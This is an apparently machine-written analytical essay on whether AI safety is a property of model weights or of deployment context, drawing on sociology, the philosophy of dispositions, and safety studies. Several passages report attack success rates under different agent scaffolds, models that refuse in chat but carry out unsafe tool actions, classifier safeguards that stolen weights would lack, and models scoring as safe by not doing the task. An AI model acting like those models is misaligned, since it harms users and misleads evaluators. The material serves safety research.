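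Grint and Woolgar saw this as a story about authority, in which insiders could speak for the machine and an outsider couldn't. Hutchby's simpler explanation was that the plug did not fit the socket. Bloomfield, Latham and Vurdubakis (2010), in *Bodies, Technologies and Action Possibilities*, accept that any explanation has to include the plug, but say that Hutchby's leaves things out. Ruth was looking for a nonexistent socket because people who seemed to know better had told her it was there. She told herself she was being stupid, and was relieved to learn that she wasn't. It seems she also wasn't free to look for a different lead.

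They contrast her with the crew of Apollo 13, who had to shelter in their lunar module after the main spacecraft failed. The module's carbon dioxide filters would not last the journey home, and the spare filters were square and the sockets round. Engineers on the ground worked out how to join them with suit hoses, cardboard covers, plastic bags and duct tape, and the astronauts built the device from radioed instructions. The filters were still square, but the astronauts could use them because they had other objects to hand and expert help, and nobody had told them to stick to the manual.

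Bloomfield and colleagues therefore object to Hutchby's statement that artefacts *possess* affordances. A postbox lets people send letters only in a society with a postal service and a habit of writing. This is a fair correction, and it strengthens the middle way. The socket has a shape of its own, but whether Ruth can connect the printer depends on the socket, the lead, the people watching and what they allow her to try. Practice matters less for some effects than for others. Even in a country with no armies, a loaded gun is deadly to anyone it is pointed at when it goes off.

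The moderate claim that survives this dispute is that a technology's material properties limit what can happen in a given setting, and people's practices largely determine which of those possibilities occurs. This claim also fits language models trained without biology. Users cannot recover the missing knowledge by reinterpreting the model, but they can make up for some of it by supplying a paper on the subject, much as tape made the square filters usable.

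Ruth had correct evidence in front of her and doubted herself instead of the experts. Neither side drew a lesson about safety from this, but a nurse who thinks a patient looks worse than the assistant's rating may also doubt herself, particularly if her managers have told her how accurate the assistant is. A more accurate assistant could make this problem worse, since she would find it harder to believe that it had made one of its rare mistakes.

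### Politics in the design

The political theorist Langdon Winner takes nearly the opposite view to Grint and Woolgar. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), he argued that some technologies have political consequences because of how people designed them, or even because of what they are. His most famous example is a set of low bridges on Long Island, near New York. Brey (2005) summarizes the argument in *Artifacts as Social Agents*: many of the bridges were only nine feet high, too low for buses, and most Black New Yorkers relied on public transport, so the bridges kept many of them from the island and its public parks.

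Historians and sociologists have since disputed parts of this story, and Bernward Joerges argued in 1999 that the roads in question were closed to buses anyway. But the argument doesn't depend on whether the story is true. Brey observes that a nine-foot bridge discriminates against nobody where buses are lower, or where poverty doesn't follow racial lines. The Long Island bridges later began to exclude owners of camper vans, though the bridges' height hadn't changed. The height is a property of the bridge, but its effect on people depends on what they drive and can afford. Brey calls this view *contextual realism*.

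Winner's strongest claim concerns the atom bomb, which he considered "inherently political". Because the bomb is so lethal, he argued, a society that has one must keep it under a strict, centralised chain of command, whatever its politics are otherwise. Brey replies that the immediate cause of the tight security is people's belief that the bomb is lethal, not the lethality itself. This is true but does little to weaken Winner's argument, because the belief is correct. If a government stopped believing the bomb was lethal, it could dismiss the guards, but the bomb would be just as lethal and much easier to steal. A government can choose to leave its bomb unguarded, but there may be no safe way to do so.

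Something similar could be true of a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. If its weights are dangerous in the wrong hands and can't be recalled, any organisation that has them must restrict access, however open it would like to be. Good practice among the intended users wouldn't be enough. This doesn't follow for a model that is merely useful for writing emails, and Winner never claimed that all technologies were like the bomb.

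Winner also criticised the constructivists, in Brey's summary, for studying the groups that help to shape a technology and neglecting those it affects who had no say in it. This neglect is a serious problem for anyone who wants to explain safety by looking at use. A model that measured illness by the cost of treatment underestimated the needs of some American patients, who never used it themselves. Hospital staff could have used its scores smoothly and efficiently, and those patients would still have missed out on care.

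### How practice drifts

A safe way of working may not last. Orlikowski says that patterns of use are only "stabilized-for-now", because people can change them each time they use a technology. The change may come from a software update, a new regulation, a colleague's tip or carelessness, as when workers forget to attach a machine's safety guard. But early habits can also persist. Orlikowski cites her research with Marcie Tyre, which found that people in factories quickly settled into ways of using new equipment and kept to them despite continuing problems.

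Some departures from the official procedure are improvements. Zeta's managers expected specialists to type the details of each call into the database during the call. Many specialists found that this distracted them from the customer, so they took notes on paper and typed them up straight afterwards. The managers accepted this because it worked, but a harmful shortcut can also seem to work for a long time.

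Suppose the clinic's assistant wrongly rates one patient in every 1,000 as routine, and the clinic sees 20 patients a day. One busy week, the nurses stop checking the routine ratings. Over the next 20 working days, the assistant will rate 400 patients. The chance that it makes no such mistake is 0.999 to the power of 400, or about 67%. About two in three clinics would therefore get through the month without an error, and many of the rest would have one that did no visible harm. Most of the nurses who tried the shortcut would see nothing go wrong, and new colleagues would learn it as the normal way to work.

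The sociologist Diane Vaughan called a process like this the *normalisation of deviance* in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the shuttle disaster that killed all seven people on board. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and hot gas was never supposed to damage them. In 1981, after the second shuttle flight, engineers found that it had. They calculated that a ring could survive more damage than they had seen, and noted that each joint had a second ring as a backup, so they classed the damage as an acceptable risk. When it happened again, they used the same explanation, and when it was worse, they extended the explanation, until they came to expect damage that the design was not supposed to allow.

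Vaughan concluded that managers had mostly followed the rules, and that the rules allowed the organisation to accept a little more risk at each review. She had originally suspected managers of knowingly breaking the rules to keep to the launch schedule. The engineers who warned against launching in the cold worked for the company that made the boosters. Years of official reviews had found the joints acceptable, so these engineers had to prove that cold caused the damage. They couldn't, and their own managers overruled them.

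This history supports the sociologists, because inspecting the rings alone would not have revealed how NASA had come to interpret the damage. It also shows where Grint and Woolgar go wrong. By 1986 the people in charge had agreed on how to interpret the joints, but their agreement did not stop the rubber from stiffening in the cold and sealing too slowly.

Vaughan studied one organisation in depth and knew the outcome, which makes it easier to pick out the warnings that mattered. Most engineers who accept a small anomaly never have a disaster. Her work doesn't show which of the clinic's shortcuts are dangerous, but it does suggest that staff write down in advance what result would make them stop. If they decide only after an error, they are likely to judge it by what they have got used to.

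### Moving a tool to another setting

Andrew Selbst, danah boyd and colleagues brought these ideas to machine learning in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019). They wrote about fairness, but much of what they say applies to other harms. They describe five "traps" for researchers who treat a social problem as purely technical. In the *framing trap*, for example, developers make sure that software for predicting reoffending gives fair scores, but don't consider how judges will use them. If judges follow the scores for some defendants and ignore them for others, the decisions may be unfair even though the scores are fair.

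The *portability trap* is to assume that a tool designed for one social setting will be accurate and harmless in another. Selbst and colleagues trace it to programmers' habit of writing reusable code, which saves work. To a programmer, predicting who will repay a loan and who will commit another crime can look like the same task, since both sort people into two groups using past data. But a bank and a criminal court owe people different things, so a definition of fairness that suits one may not suit the other.

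People can fall into this trap even when the tool's task stays the same. Suppose a clinic uses an AI assistant to rate how urgently patients need care, and a nurse walks through the waiting room every half hour. Patients rated "routine" wait where the nurse can see if they get worse. A second clinic buys the same assistant because of the first clinic's excellent results, but it sends routine patients home with an appointment for the following week. The assistant may make no more mistakes there, but nobody at the clinic will see a patient getting worse. The first clinic's good results came partly from the nurse's rounds, which the second clinic doesn't have and may not have known about.

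Similar differences can arise inside one hospital. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, observed radiologists using AI diagnostic tools in three departments of a large American hospital. In all three, the tools sometimes disagreed with the doctors and gave no reasons. Doctors in only one department regularly investigated the reasons for the disagreements and used what they found in their final judgements. The departments had different tools and different diagnoses to make, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of practice as well as Barley's does. But it shows that doctors may not use an AI tool as a second opinion even when it was installed for that purpose.

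The portability trap is very hard to avoid with general-purpose models, because developers sell them largely on being usable almost anywhere. Selbst and colleagues recommend that designers study the social setting before deciding what to build, or whether to build anything. A company with millions of customers can't do this for each of them. The second clinic could study its own waiting room, but its staff didn't train the model and may not hear when the supplier changes it.

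## Whether context is part of safety or only an input to the model

The two clinics used the same assistant with the same weights, but patients were in more danger at one than at the other. Someone who thinks safety lies in the model can accept this and still insist that the model itself was no different, and that the second clinic just used its answers in a riskier way. Whether this is a good reply depends on what kind of property safety is. Philosophers have argued over a very similar question about keys, cities and pieces of glass.

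### The model as a fixed function

A trained model is a fixed mathematical function. In principle, someone could write it out as an enormous table, with a row for each possible input that lists the probability of every possible answer.

Much of what people call context reaches the model as part of its input. A company's standing instructions, earlier conversations and web pages found by a search tool are all text that the software places alongside the user's question. Changing the context therefore seems only to select a different response from those that training has already fixed. Any dangerous responses were among them when training ended, whether or not anyone ever enters the inputs that produce them.

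This objection explains well the cases where context seems to change a model. The version of GPT-4o that researchers trained on poisonous fish recipes behaved worse when a question mentioned a fishing trip, but the question didn't change its weights. A chatbot whose replies seem to grow gloomier over three months of conversation may likewise be the same function with a longer input.

This describes the model correctly unless someone retrains it. But the table leaves out two things that matter for safety. The first is which rows people will use, since most rows are for text that nobody will ever type. The second is what happens to the model's output. An instruction to delete a folder does nothing if it is only displayed on a screen, but it destroys files if the software around the model carries it out. A filter can also block an answer, or a nurse can overrule it. Context is therefore part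 of safety as well as an input to the model.

The objector can still argue that the model is dangerous because it *would* cause harm if someone gave it the wrong input and acted on the output. Philosophers call this kind of property a disposition.

### The key and the changed lock

A *disposition* is a tendency or power to behave in some way in certain circumstances. A fragile vase tends to break if someone drops it, and it is fragile even if nobody ever does. A model's capabilities and propensities are dispositions too.

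The philosopher David Lewis held that dispositions are intrinsic. In 1997 he wrote that exact duplicates have the same dispositions, provided they are subject to the same laws of nature. He needed this condition because, under different physics, glass with the same structure might bend and spring back instead of breaking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions*, most philosophers working on the subject routinely accepted the principle, and only David Armstrong had argued for it. If the principle also holds for the disposition to cause harm, two copies of a model are equally dangerous wherever they are.

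Jennifer McKitrick disagreed in *A Case for Extrinsic Dispositions* (2003). She counts an object's disposition as extrinsic if a perfect duplicate of the object could lack it in different surroundings. Her first example, taken from Sydney Shoemaker, is a key's power to open a certain front door. If a locksmith changes the lock, the key loses this power, although it is a perfect duplicate of its earlier self.

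Weight is a similar case. A bag of flour presses a kitchen scale down much further on Earth than it would on the Moon, although its mass is the same in both places. McKitrick also describes a city that enemy aircraft could destroy until someone builds a defence system outside it that shoots down every hostile aircraft. The city is then no longer vulnerable to air attack, although nothing inside it has changed. The system has to be outside because building it inside would have changed the city itself, so the city before and after would not have been duplicates.

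McKitrick counts these properties as dispositions because they have the same marks as fragility. The object typically does or undergoes something, such as opening the door, and certain circumstances bring this about. The event would happen if those circumstances arose, and we can name the property by saying what the object is "disposed to" do.

### Is the power in the key after all?

Park (2017) argues in *Against Extrinsic Dispositions* that several of McKitrick's examples are mistaken. He points out that a thing can have a disposition that it never shows. The key would still open the door if someone put the old lock back, so he concludes that it has kept its power. Likewise, he thinks the city is still vulnerable, because it would be vulnerable if someone destroyed the defence system.

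This reasoning also leads to false conclusions. Any key would open Shoemaker's door if a locksmith fitted a lock to match, so by the same logic every key has the power to open every door. A coin would count as dangerous, because it would kill people if a government fired missiles whenever it came up heads. And saying that the city *would* be vulnerable without its defences suggests that it isn't vulnerable now.

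Park also argues that extrinsic dispositions explain nothing, because the key's shape and solidity account for its effect on the lock without any further property. He is right that nobody should look for an extra ingredient in the key. But explaining why the door opens requires the lock's shape as well as the key's, and saying that the key can open this door is a short way of describing how the two fit. His definition of a disposition also fits models badly, because it requires that a thing with a disposition would interact with another thing so that both change, and answering a question leaves a model's weights as they were.

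Park's last argument is about a piece of glass that is alone in the universe. Most people would call it fragile, although there is nothing to strike it, and he thinks McKitrick's definition can't allow this. But McKitrick asks only what would typically make the glass break, and that doesn't have to exist nearby. The example also shows a difference between fragility and danger, because it is odd to call the glass dangerous when there is nobody it could cut.

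A better reply to McKitrick is that we can describe an intrinsic disposition by its relation to something else. George Molnar suggested that the key's power to open Shoemaker's door is really the power to open locks of a certain type, one of which happens to be on that door. The key keeps this power when the locksmith changes the lock. Similarly, we have to mention other computers to describe a model's ability to write working attack code, but every copy of the weights has that ability.

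McKitrick answers that Shoemaker cares about opening locks of a certain type only as a means of getting through his front door. Even if the power to open his door depends on the more general power to open such locks, it is still an extrinsic disposition. The current entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy follows her in treating Lewis's principle as false.

Both descriptions of the key are true, and which one matters depends on the purpose. A thief who collects keys wants to know what types of lock they open, much as someone deciding whether to publish a model's weights has to consider what they could be used for in any setting. A parent deciding whether a child may use a chatbot is concerned with one particular setting, like Shoemaker at his door. If safety means freedom from unacceptable risk of harm, it depends on who could be harmed and what protects them, so it is more like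 the city's vulnerability than the glass's fragility. The weights still matter, even though the context can change.

### One model released as two products

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend important software. They are a real case of duplicates, since Anthropic describes them as the same underlying model with different safeguards.

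Fable has *classifiers*, separate AI systems that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy its abilities into a competing model. When a classifier detects either in Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the app notifies the user. This is supposed to be safe because Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete high-risk requests, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity restrictions for the first users of Mythos. It also planned to give selected biologists a third version that lifts the biology and chemistry restrictions but keeps the cybersecurity ones.

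Fable and Mythos are the same in most uses. Anthropic found that more than 95% of Fable sessions never involved Opus 4.8, and that in those sessions Fable performed as well as Mythos. It measured how often Mythos misbehaved, for example by deceiving users, and inferred that Fable would misbehave about as often because it has the same underlying model. This inference follows Lewis's principle, and it is reasonable for tendencies that come from the weights, as long as the two products receive similar requests.

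Mythos and Fable differ greatly in how much they help an attacker. Anthropic (2026) reports in the system card, its detailed account of the model's abilities and risks, that Mythos scored far ahead of Opus 4.8 in tests of skills such as writing exploits, while Fable performed about as well as Opus 4.8. Fable made no progress on Anthropic's attack tasks when the classifiers simply blocked its answers, though nobody tried to evade the classifiers in those tests. Two copies of the same weights therefore passed or failed the same test depending on the software around them.

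Someone who thinks safety lies in the model can compare Fable with its safeguards to a glass cup packed for the post. The packing stops the cup from breaking without making it any less fragile. Philosophers call this *masking* a disposition. A thief who stole the weights would get the model without the safeguards. Anthropic thinks that a determined state with large resources could have a significant chance of getting the biological capabilities without them.

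Whether an AI system is safe in use depends on the model and its context together. Anthropic's claim that it has made Fable "safe for general use" is about this combined safety. Whether a safeguard counts as context depends on where we draw the system's boundary. If "Fable" means the whole product, the classifiers are part of it and its safety could be partly intrinsic, but if the name means only the weights, the same classifiers are part of the context.

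Fable isn't safer than Mythos in every way, despite having more safeguards. Because the public can use it, Anthropic had to consider two more ways a misaligned model could do harm, by undermining research at other large AI developers or decisions in major governments. These dangers arise from who uses the model, and a classifier that looks for questions about viruses does little to reduce them. Anthropic judged the overall risk from misaligned actions to be very low, but higher than for its models before Mythos Preview.

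Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, again describes one model in two forms with different levels of safeguards.

### Harm as an average over a setting

A formula can separate what the weights contribute to harm from what the setting contributes. The expected harm per request from a model *M* in a setting *S* is

*H*(*M*, *S*) = Σ *P*(*x* | *S*) × *P*(*y* | *x*, *M*) × *D*(*x*, *y*, *S*)

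*P*(*x* | *S*) is the probability that the model receives the input *x* in the setting *S*, and *P*(*y* | *x*, *M*) is the probability that the model *M* responds with the output *y*. *D*(*x*, *y*, *S*) is the average damage this output does, given the tools connected to the model and the people who read or act on its answers. We multiply these three numbers for every combination of input and output, then add up the results, as the sign Σ indicates.

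Only *P*(*y* | *x*, *M*) comes from the weights, and it is the fixed function that the original objection described. The setting determines the other two terms. If the two clinics had similar patients, the whole difference between them was in *D*, because a mistaken "routine" did less damage where a nurse walked past every half hour.

The formula treats requests as separate, but in a long conversation the model's answers influence what the user types next. We can deal with this by letting *x* and *y* stand for everything each side writes in a conversation, though the model then affects the inputs as well as the outputs. The formula also gives only an average, which doesn't show who gets hurt. A chatbot with a million users could have a tiny expected harm per request even if nearly all the harm fell on a few despairing teenagers.

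### When the ranking reverses

Suppose people ask two models which doses of common medicines are dangerous. The cautious model gives a full answer one time in ten and otherwise withholds the figures, while the frank model gives a full answer nine times in ten. These numbers are invented.

In a public app, one question in 100 is about dangerous doses. A full answer to such a question does 50 units of harm on average, because a few of the people asking are thinking of hurting themselves, and withholding the answer does none. In a hospital, one question in five is about dangerous doses, and these questions come from staff treating poisoned patients. A full answer does no harm there, but withholding it does five units of harm because it delays treatment. Other questions lead to no harm in either place.

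In the app, ten out of 1,000 questions are about doses. The cautious model answers one of them in full, causing 50 units of harm, and the frank model answers nine, causing 450. In the hospital, 200 out of 1,000 questions are about doses. The cautious model withholds 180 answers and the frank model withholds 20.

| Expected harm per 1,000 questions (invented numbers) | Public app | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
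| Cautious model | 50 | 900 |
| Frank model | 450 | 100 |

Which of these models is safer depends on the setting. Averaging over both settings would give an overall answer, but it requires knowing what share of the questions comes from each. The cautious model does less harm overall only if more than two-thirds of the questions come from the app. If exactly two-thirds do, using either model everywhere would cause about 333 units of harm per 1,000 questions, while using the cautious model in the app and the frank one in the hospital would cause about 67.

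A third, careless model gives full answers as often as the frank one, but one in ten of them contains a wrong figure, which does 20 more units of harm in either setting. Its totals are 468 in the app and 460 in the hospital. The frank model is safer than the careless one in both places, so someone choosing between them doesn't need to know where the model will run.

So a property can depend on context even when the ranking it gives stays the same. A stone weighs less on the Moon than on Earth, but the heavier of two stones on Earth is also the heavier on the Moon, so we can rank stones by weight without saying where they are. We can't rank keys this way by their power to open doors, because one key may open only the front door and another only the back.

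A developer that can't control where its model is used may prefer to compare models by the worst harm they would do in any setting. This comparison still depends on context, because the developer has to decide which settings to include. The frank model is safer than the cautious one by this standard, with a worst total of 450 instead of 900, but the cautious model is safer if the developer leaves out hospitals.

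### Do real models behave like stones or keys?

Some evidence supports each pattern. In OpenAI's comparison, the model trained to give safe partial answers was at least as safe as the model trained the older way, on both ambiguous and openly malicious requests.

Mythos 5 has a more mixed record. Anthropic reports that it achieved the best result yet on an outside test of *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. But some of its responses to users discussing suicide and self-harm were worse than those of earlier models. So an office that wants a model to sort its email might have good reason to prefer Mythos 5 to earlier models, while a helpline might have good reason not to. Because the tests didn't measure how many people were harmed, they only suggest that the models' safety ranking would reverse between these two uses.

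Anthropic largely dealt with the worse responses by changing the standing instructions in its own Claude app, and is working on a training fix for future models. The fixed-function objection is correct that those instructions are an input, but a company building its own product on the same weights would have to supply its own instructions. Two teenagers could ask the same model the same question through different apps, and only one might get the better answer.

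Safety rankings also depend on what counts as harm. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a virus useful for delivering gene therapy. Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic hadn't trained them for the task. The same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus. A model without it would be safer in an attacker's hands, but using it at a gene-therapy company might delay a treatment. If such delays don't count as harm, the less capable model is at least as safe in both settings, but by that standard a model that could do nothing would be the safest.

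### What is verbal and what is empirical

Park and McKitrick agree that the key hasn't changed and that the door won't open. They disagree about whether the key has lost a disposition, and no experiment could settle that. Part of the dispute about AI is likewise about what a word means. If "unsafe" means able to cause serious harm in some setting, Fable and Mythos are equally unsafe, because they have the same weights. If "unsafe" means likely to cause too much harm where people actually use the system, one may be unsafe and the other not.

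Either usage is acceptable, but switching between them can mislead people. A developer might test a product with its filters in place, announce that the model is safe, and then publish the weights without the filters. A critic might show that a model's weights contain dangerous knowledge and conclude that everyone using the filtered product is in danger.

We don't know without testing how often the safety ranking of real models changes between settings, or whether harm varies more between models or between settings. The tests would need to cover several models in several settings, with the tools and kinds of users each setting would have. If the ranking rarely changes, a buyer can rely on a general safety score to choose a model, even though the amount of harm depends on context. But if it often changes, the model with the best general score may be the wrong one for a particular hospital.

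## What changes when the same model meets different software and users

Researchers can measure how a model's surroundings affect safety by keeping the weights the same, changing one thing around them, and comparing the answers. Several teams have done this with software. It is harder with people, because the same patient can't go through the same illness twice, so the best studies of users assign them to groups at random. Other studies compare a model's laboratory score with its results in a clinic. These can show that the score predicted the results poorly, but if the patients, equipment and task all changed at once, they can't show which change was responsible.

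### Giving a model documents to read

Many companies use *retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG, in which software searches a collection of documents, such as manuals or medical guidelines, for passages related to the user's question and adds them to the prompt. RAG is popular because a model makes fewer things up when the prompt includes a source. This doesn't necessarily make the model safer, even when the documents are harmless.

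An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, tested eleven models, from small open ones to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They asked each model 5,592 harmful questions, with and without five passages from Wikipedia, and used another model to judge whether the answers were unsafe. Eight of the eleven gave many more unsafe answers when they had the passages. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions without passages and 9.2% with them, and the number of harm categories in which it gave unsafe answers rose from seven to all 16.

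Dangerous passages explain only a small part of this increase. The team found harmful material in 5.3% of the sets of passages. Llama-3-8B answered unsafely 31.5% of the time when it had one of those sets and 7.9% of the time when it had a harmless one. Because harmless sets were far more common, they accounted for about 7.5 percentage points of the model's overall 9.2% rate of unsafe answers. In one case, a model turned a passage about police tracking vehicles by GPS into advice on using GPS to evade pursuit. In others, the model added dangerous facts from its training, despite instructions to use only the passages. An and colleagues suspect that models learn to refuse harmful questions asked without sources, and that this training carries over poorly to summarising sources.

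Since the weights and questions stayed the same, the difference must come from what the software added. It added both the documents and an instruction to answer from them, so the experiment measures only their combined effect.

The choice of model still mattered a lot. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of unsafe answers rose only from 0.3% to about 1%, and the models' safety ranking stayed mostly the same. The main exception was Gemma-7B, which looked safe with passages largely because it was bad at using them. It declined to answer 22.2% of harmless questions even though the passages contained the answers.

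In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) varied the documents more carefully. They used a language model to help write harmful questions whose answers are in Wikipedia, and put 346 of them to five small open models. They tested each model under four conditions: no documents, documents that included the answer, documents on the same topic that didn't include it, and random harmless documents.

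All five models gave unsafe answers most often when the documents included the answer. Qwen-2.5-7B, for example, gave the correct harmful answer 15.9% of the time without documents and 82.9% of the time with a document that contained it. Documents that were only on the same topic made Qwen clearly less safe and Phi-4 slightly less safe, but the other three models gave unsafe answers about as often as without documents, or less often. Random documents made every model safer, so a longer prompt alone does not make the models less safe.

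These results suggest that harmless documents make only some models less safe, a weaker claim than An and colleagues made. The models' safety ranking also changed with the setting. Qwen was the third safest of the five models without documents and the least safe when the documents contained the answer. The harm in this test would be small because anyone can read Wikipedia. It could be greater if a company connected a model to its unpublished research.

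### Splitting a question into parts

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) put 2,617 questions to six leading models from early 2026, both directly and through three scaffolds. Gringras had publicly registered most of the plan beforehand. One scaffold gave the model simple tools, such as a calculator. In another, a second copy of the model checked the first copy's answer for bias, falsehood and danger, and the first copy could then revise it. In the third, called *map-reduce*, the model divided the question into parts, worked on each in a separate call, and then combined the results.

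The questions tested for social bias, false beliefs, agreeing with whatever the user thinks, and refusing the wrong requests. Across the 60,112 answers Gringras analysed, the models gave the safe answer 75.9% of the time when asked directly, 75.1% with tools, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. Gringras had decided beforehand to treat differences of up to two percentage points as negligible, so only map-reduce made a meaningful difference overall.

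Much of that difference may come from a flaw in how the scaffold passed on the questions. Most were multiple-choice, but the calls that worked on the separate parts almost never included the options. When Gringras restored the options for 200 of the questions, four models recovered 40% to 91% of what they had lost, though Llama 4 recovered nothing. The format of a question can affect the score even without a scaffold. In a separate experiment, models resisted agreeing with the user 33.7% of the time when they chose from a list and 53.3% of the time when they answered in their own words. Part of this gap may come from the scoring, because software matched the multiple-choice answers to a key while another model graded the free-form answers.

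The overall figures also hide large differences between models. The table shows the share of safe answers from each of the five models that Gringras could score on all four kinds of question.

| Model | Asked directly | Through map-reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | 66.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | 66.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | 55.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | 67.9% |

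Llama 4 was the least safe of these models when asked directly, but the second safest with map-reduce. Although its lead over Mistral and GPT-5.2 is too small to mean much, it was clearly no longer last. On the questions about agreeing with the user, map-reduce made Opus's score 16.8 percentage points worse and Llama's 18.8 points better.

Even the critic, which was meant to make answers safer, made answers to some questions less accurate. Some of the bias questions describe two people without identifying which of them did something, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. The critic raised accuracy on these questions from 96.8% to 98.6%, but lowered it from 84.9% to 67.9% on questions where the passage identified the person responsible. In a follow-up experiment, strong instructions to look for bias made models more likely to answer that they couldn't tell, even when the passage contained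 the answer.

Gringras calculates that the type of scaffold explains only 0.5% of the variation in the results, compared with 15.1% for the choice of test. The first figure is weak evidence that safety lies in the model, because it averages over models that moved in opposite directions, and none of the three scaffolds could search the web or act on anything outside the test. The study also measured answers to test questions, not actual harm. Opus 4.6 helped build the software for the experiment, which could have biased the results, but map-reduce still lowered the safety score by 5.6 points when Gringras left Opus out.

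### Scaffolds that let a model act

The choice of scaffold can affect safety much more when the model can edit files or run programs. *HarnessRisk* (2026) reports that attacks on the same model could succeed more than four times as often under one scaffold as under another. GLM-5.2 was the safest model under the Nanobot scaffold, while MiniMax M3 was the safest under two others. The scaffolds seem to differ in how they show the model where an instruction came from and what the user has authorised, but the comparison doesn't prove that this causes the differences in safety.

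A good scaffold may not make a poor model safe. In *Boiling the Frog* (2026), attacks on a Gemini model succeeded 91% to 93% of the time under each of three scaffolds. *V$^3$AST-Bench* (2026) found a similar pattern in coding. Weaker models often did harm whatever the scaffold, while stronger models were more likely to do harm under one scaffold but not another. In the same tests, models that shared a scaffold also differed widely. Qwen3.8-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol both passed 97.2% of the tasks that tested only competence, but the success rates of attacks on them differed by 39.3 percentage points. Safe behaviour in these tests seems to require both a model that can recognise danger and a scaffold that doesn't hinder it.

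A low rate of successful attacks can also be misleading. In *Boiling the Frog*, GPT-5.3 Codex had a low rate under a scaffold, but it also rarely made the harmless changes that users wanted, so its safety, much like Gemma-7B's, came from not doing the task.

Tools can weaken refusals even when the request stays the same. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) used 2,304 prompts to compare what models say with what they do. Models sometimes refused an unsafe request in chat but carried it out when they had a tool for it. In the worst case, this happened with 66% of the requests they had refused. In four of the five models, an internal signal connected with refusing was weaker when the model was choosing an action. Restoring the signal prevented only a minority of the unsafe actions in most of the models, so the weaker signal can't be the whole explanation. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms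 in Large Language Models* (2026) found that much of the change appears as soon as a tool is available, before anyone tells the model to use it. The models still held much of the information that a request was harmful, but acted on it less reliably.

These experiments separate the effect of the scaffold from that of the weights, but they don't separate the effects of the scaffold's parts. Those parts include its wording, its tools and, for models that can recognise a test, how realistic it makes the task look. The direction of the effect also varies. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) tested scaffolds built for scientific work and found that some made models more willing to help with harmful requests, while others made little difference or made them less willing.

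### When a conversation gets long

A long conversation can change a model's behaviour without any new software. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) addressed "recent heartbreaking cases" of people using ChatGPT during acute crises. THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025) reports that the company acknowledged its safeguards work well in short conversations but can become less reliable in long ones. A chatbot might therefore respond well to a first mention of suicide but badly to one that comes weeks later.

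The company gave no figures for how much weaker the safeguards became, but its admission is against its own interest, and research on other models makes it plausible. Indira Saravanan and Fraser cite work in which models drifted from their usual helpful manner during conversations that resembled therapy. Random documents made the pair's own models safer, so length alone is unlikely to be the cause, and the subject of the conversation probably matters too.

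OpenAI has since changed both the software and the models. A week after the statement, the company announced parental controls and a plan to send sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering (*Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*). By October 2025 it was sending users it identified as under 18 to a more protected version of ChatGPT (*Keeping users safe in the age of AI*, 2025). It was also building a system to predict users' ages. In May 2026 *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) described updates meant to detect danger that builds up gradually.

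The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* gives some of OpenAI's results for an updated GPT-5. The model's score for responses about suicide rose from 77% to 91%, and OpenAI says it is more than 95% reliable in longer, more difficult conversations. The figures are encouraging, but OpenAI set the standard and did the measuring. ChatGPT has so many users that a failure rate of a few per cent in such conversations could still affect many people. The conversations in the lawsuit over Mathias Habib's death took place between January and April 2026, after most of these changes and before the update in May. If his parents' account is right, the earlier changes were not enough to protect him.

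OpenAI's figures don't show how much of the improvement came from new weights and how much from new software. Passing a conversation to another model changes which weights produce the answer, but software controls when that happens.

### Patients who ask a chatbot

The best evidence on ordinary users comes from a University of Oxford study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 1,298 people in Britain written descriptions of medical problems. They asked participants to imagine being the patient and say what might be wrong and what they would do, such as stay at home, see a doctor or call an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever source they would normally use.

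When the researchers gave the descriptions straight to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

The drop seems to have several causes. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers examined closely, the person's first message left out important information. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds of all the conversations, but people often didn't include it in their final answers. Small differences in wording could also matter. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in similar words, but a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

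This study separates the effect of the user from that of the model unusually well. The models and medical problems were the same in both conditions, so the drop came from having a person describe the problem and interpret the answer. The comparison with the control group separately tests whether the models helped these people more than their usual sources did. However, the participants were only playing patients, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully, or panic. The models also date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details, which would make them less dependent on the user.

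Users who give more information about themselves may still not get safe enough advice. Kempermann and colleagues, who had found that identical answers scored lower when rescored for vulnerable clients, ran a second experiment in which the question included one, three or five facts about the client, such as income or debts. To choose realistic facts, they asked regular chatbot users what they would be likely to mention and professionals what an adviser most needed to know. The two groups chose largely the same facts.

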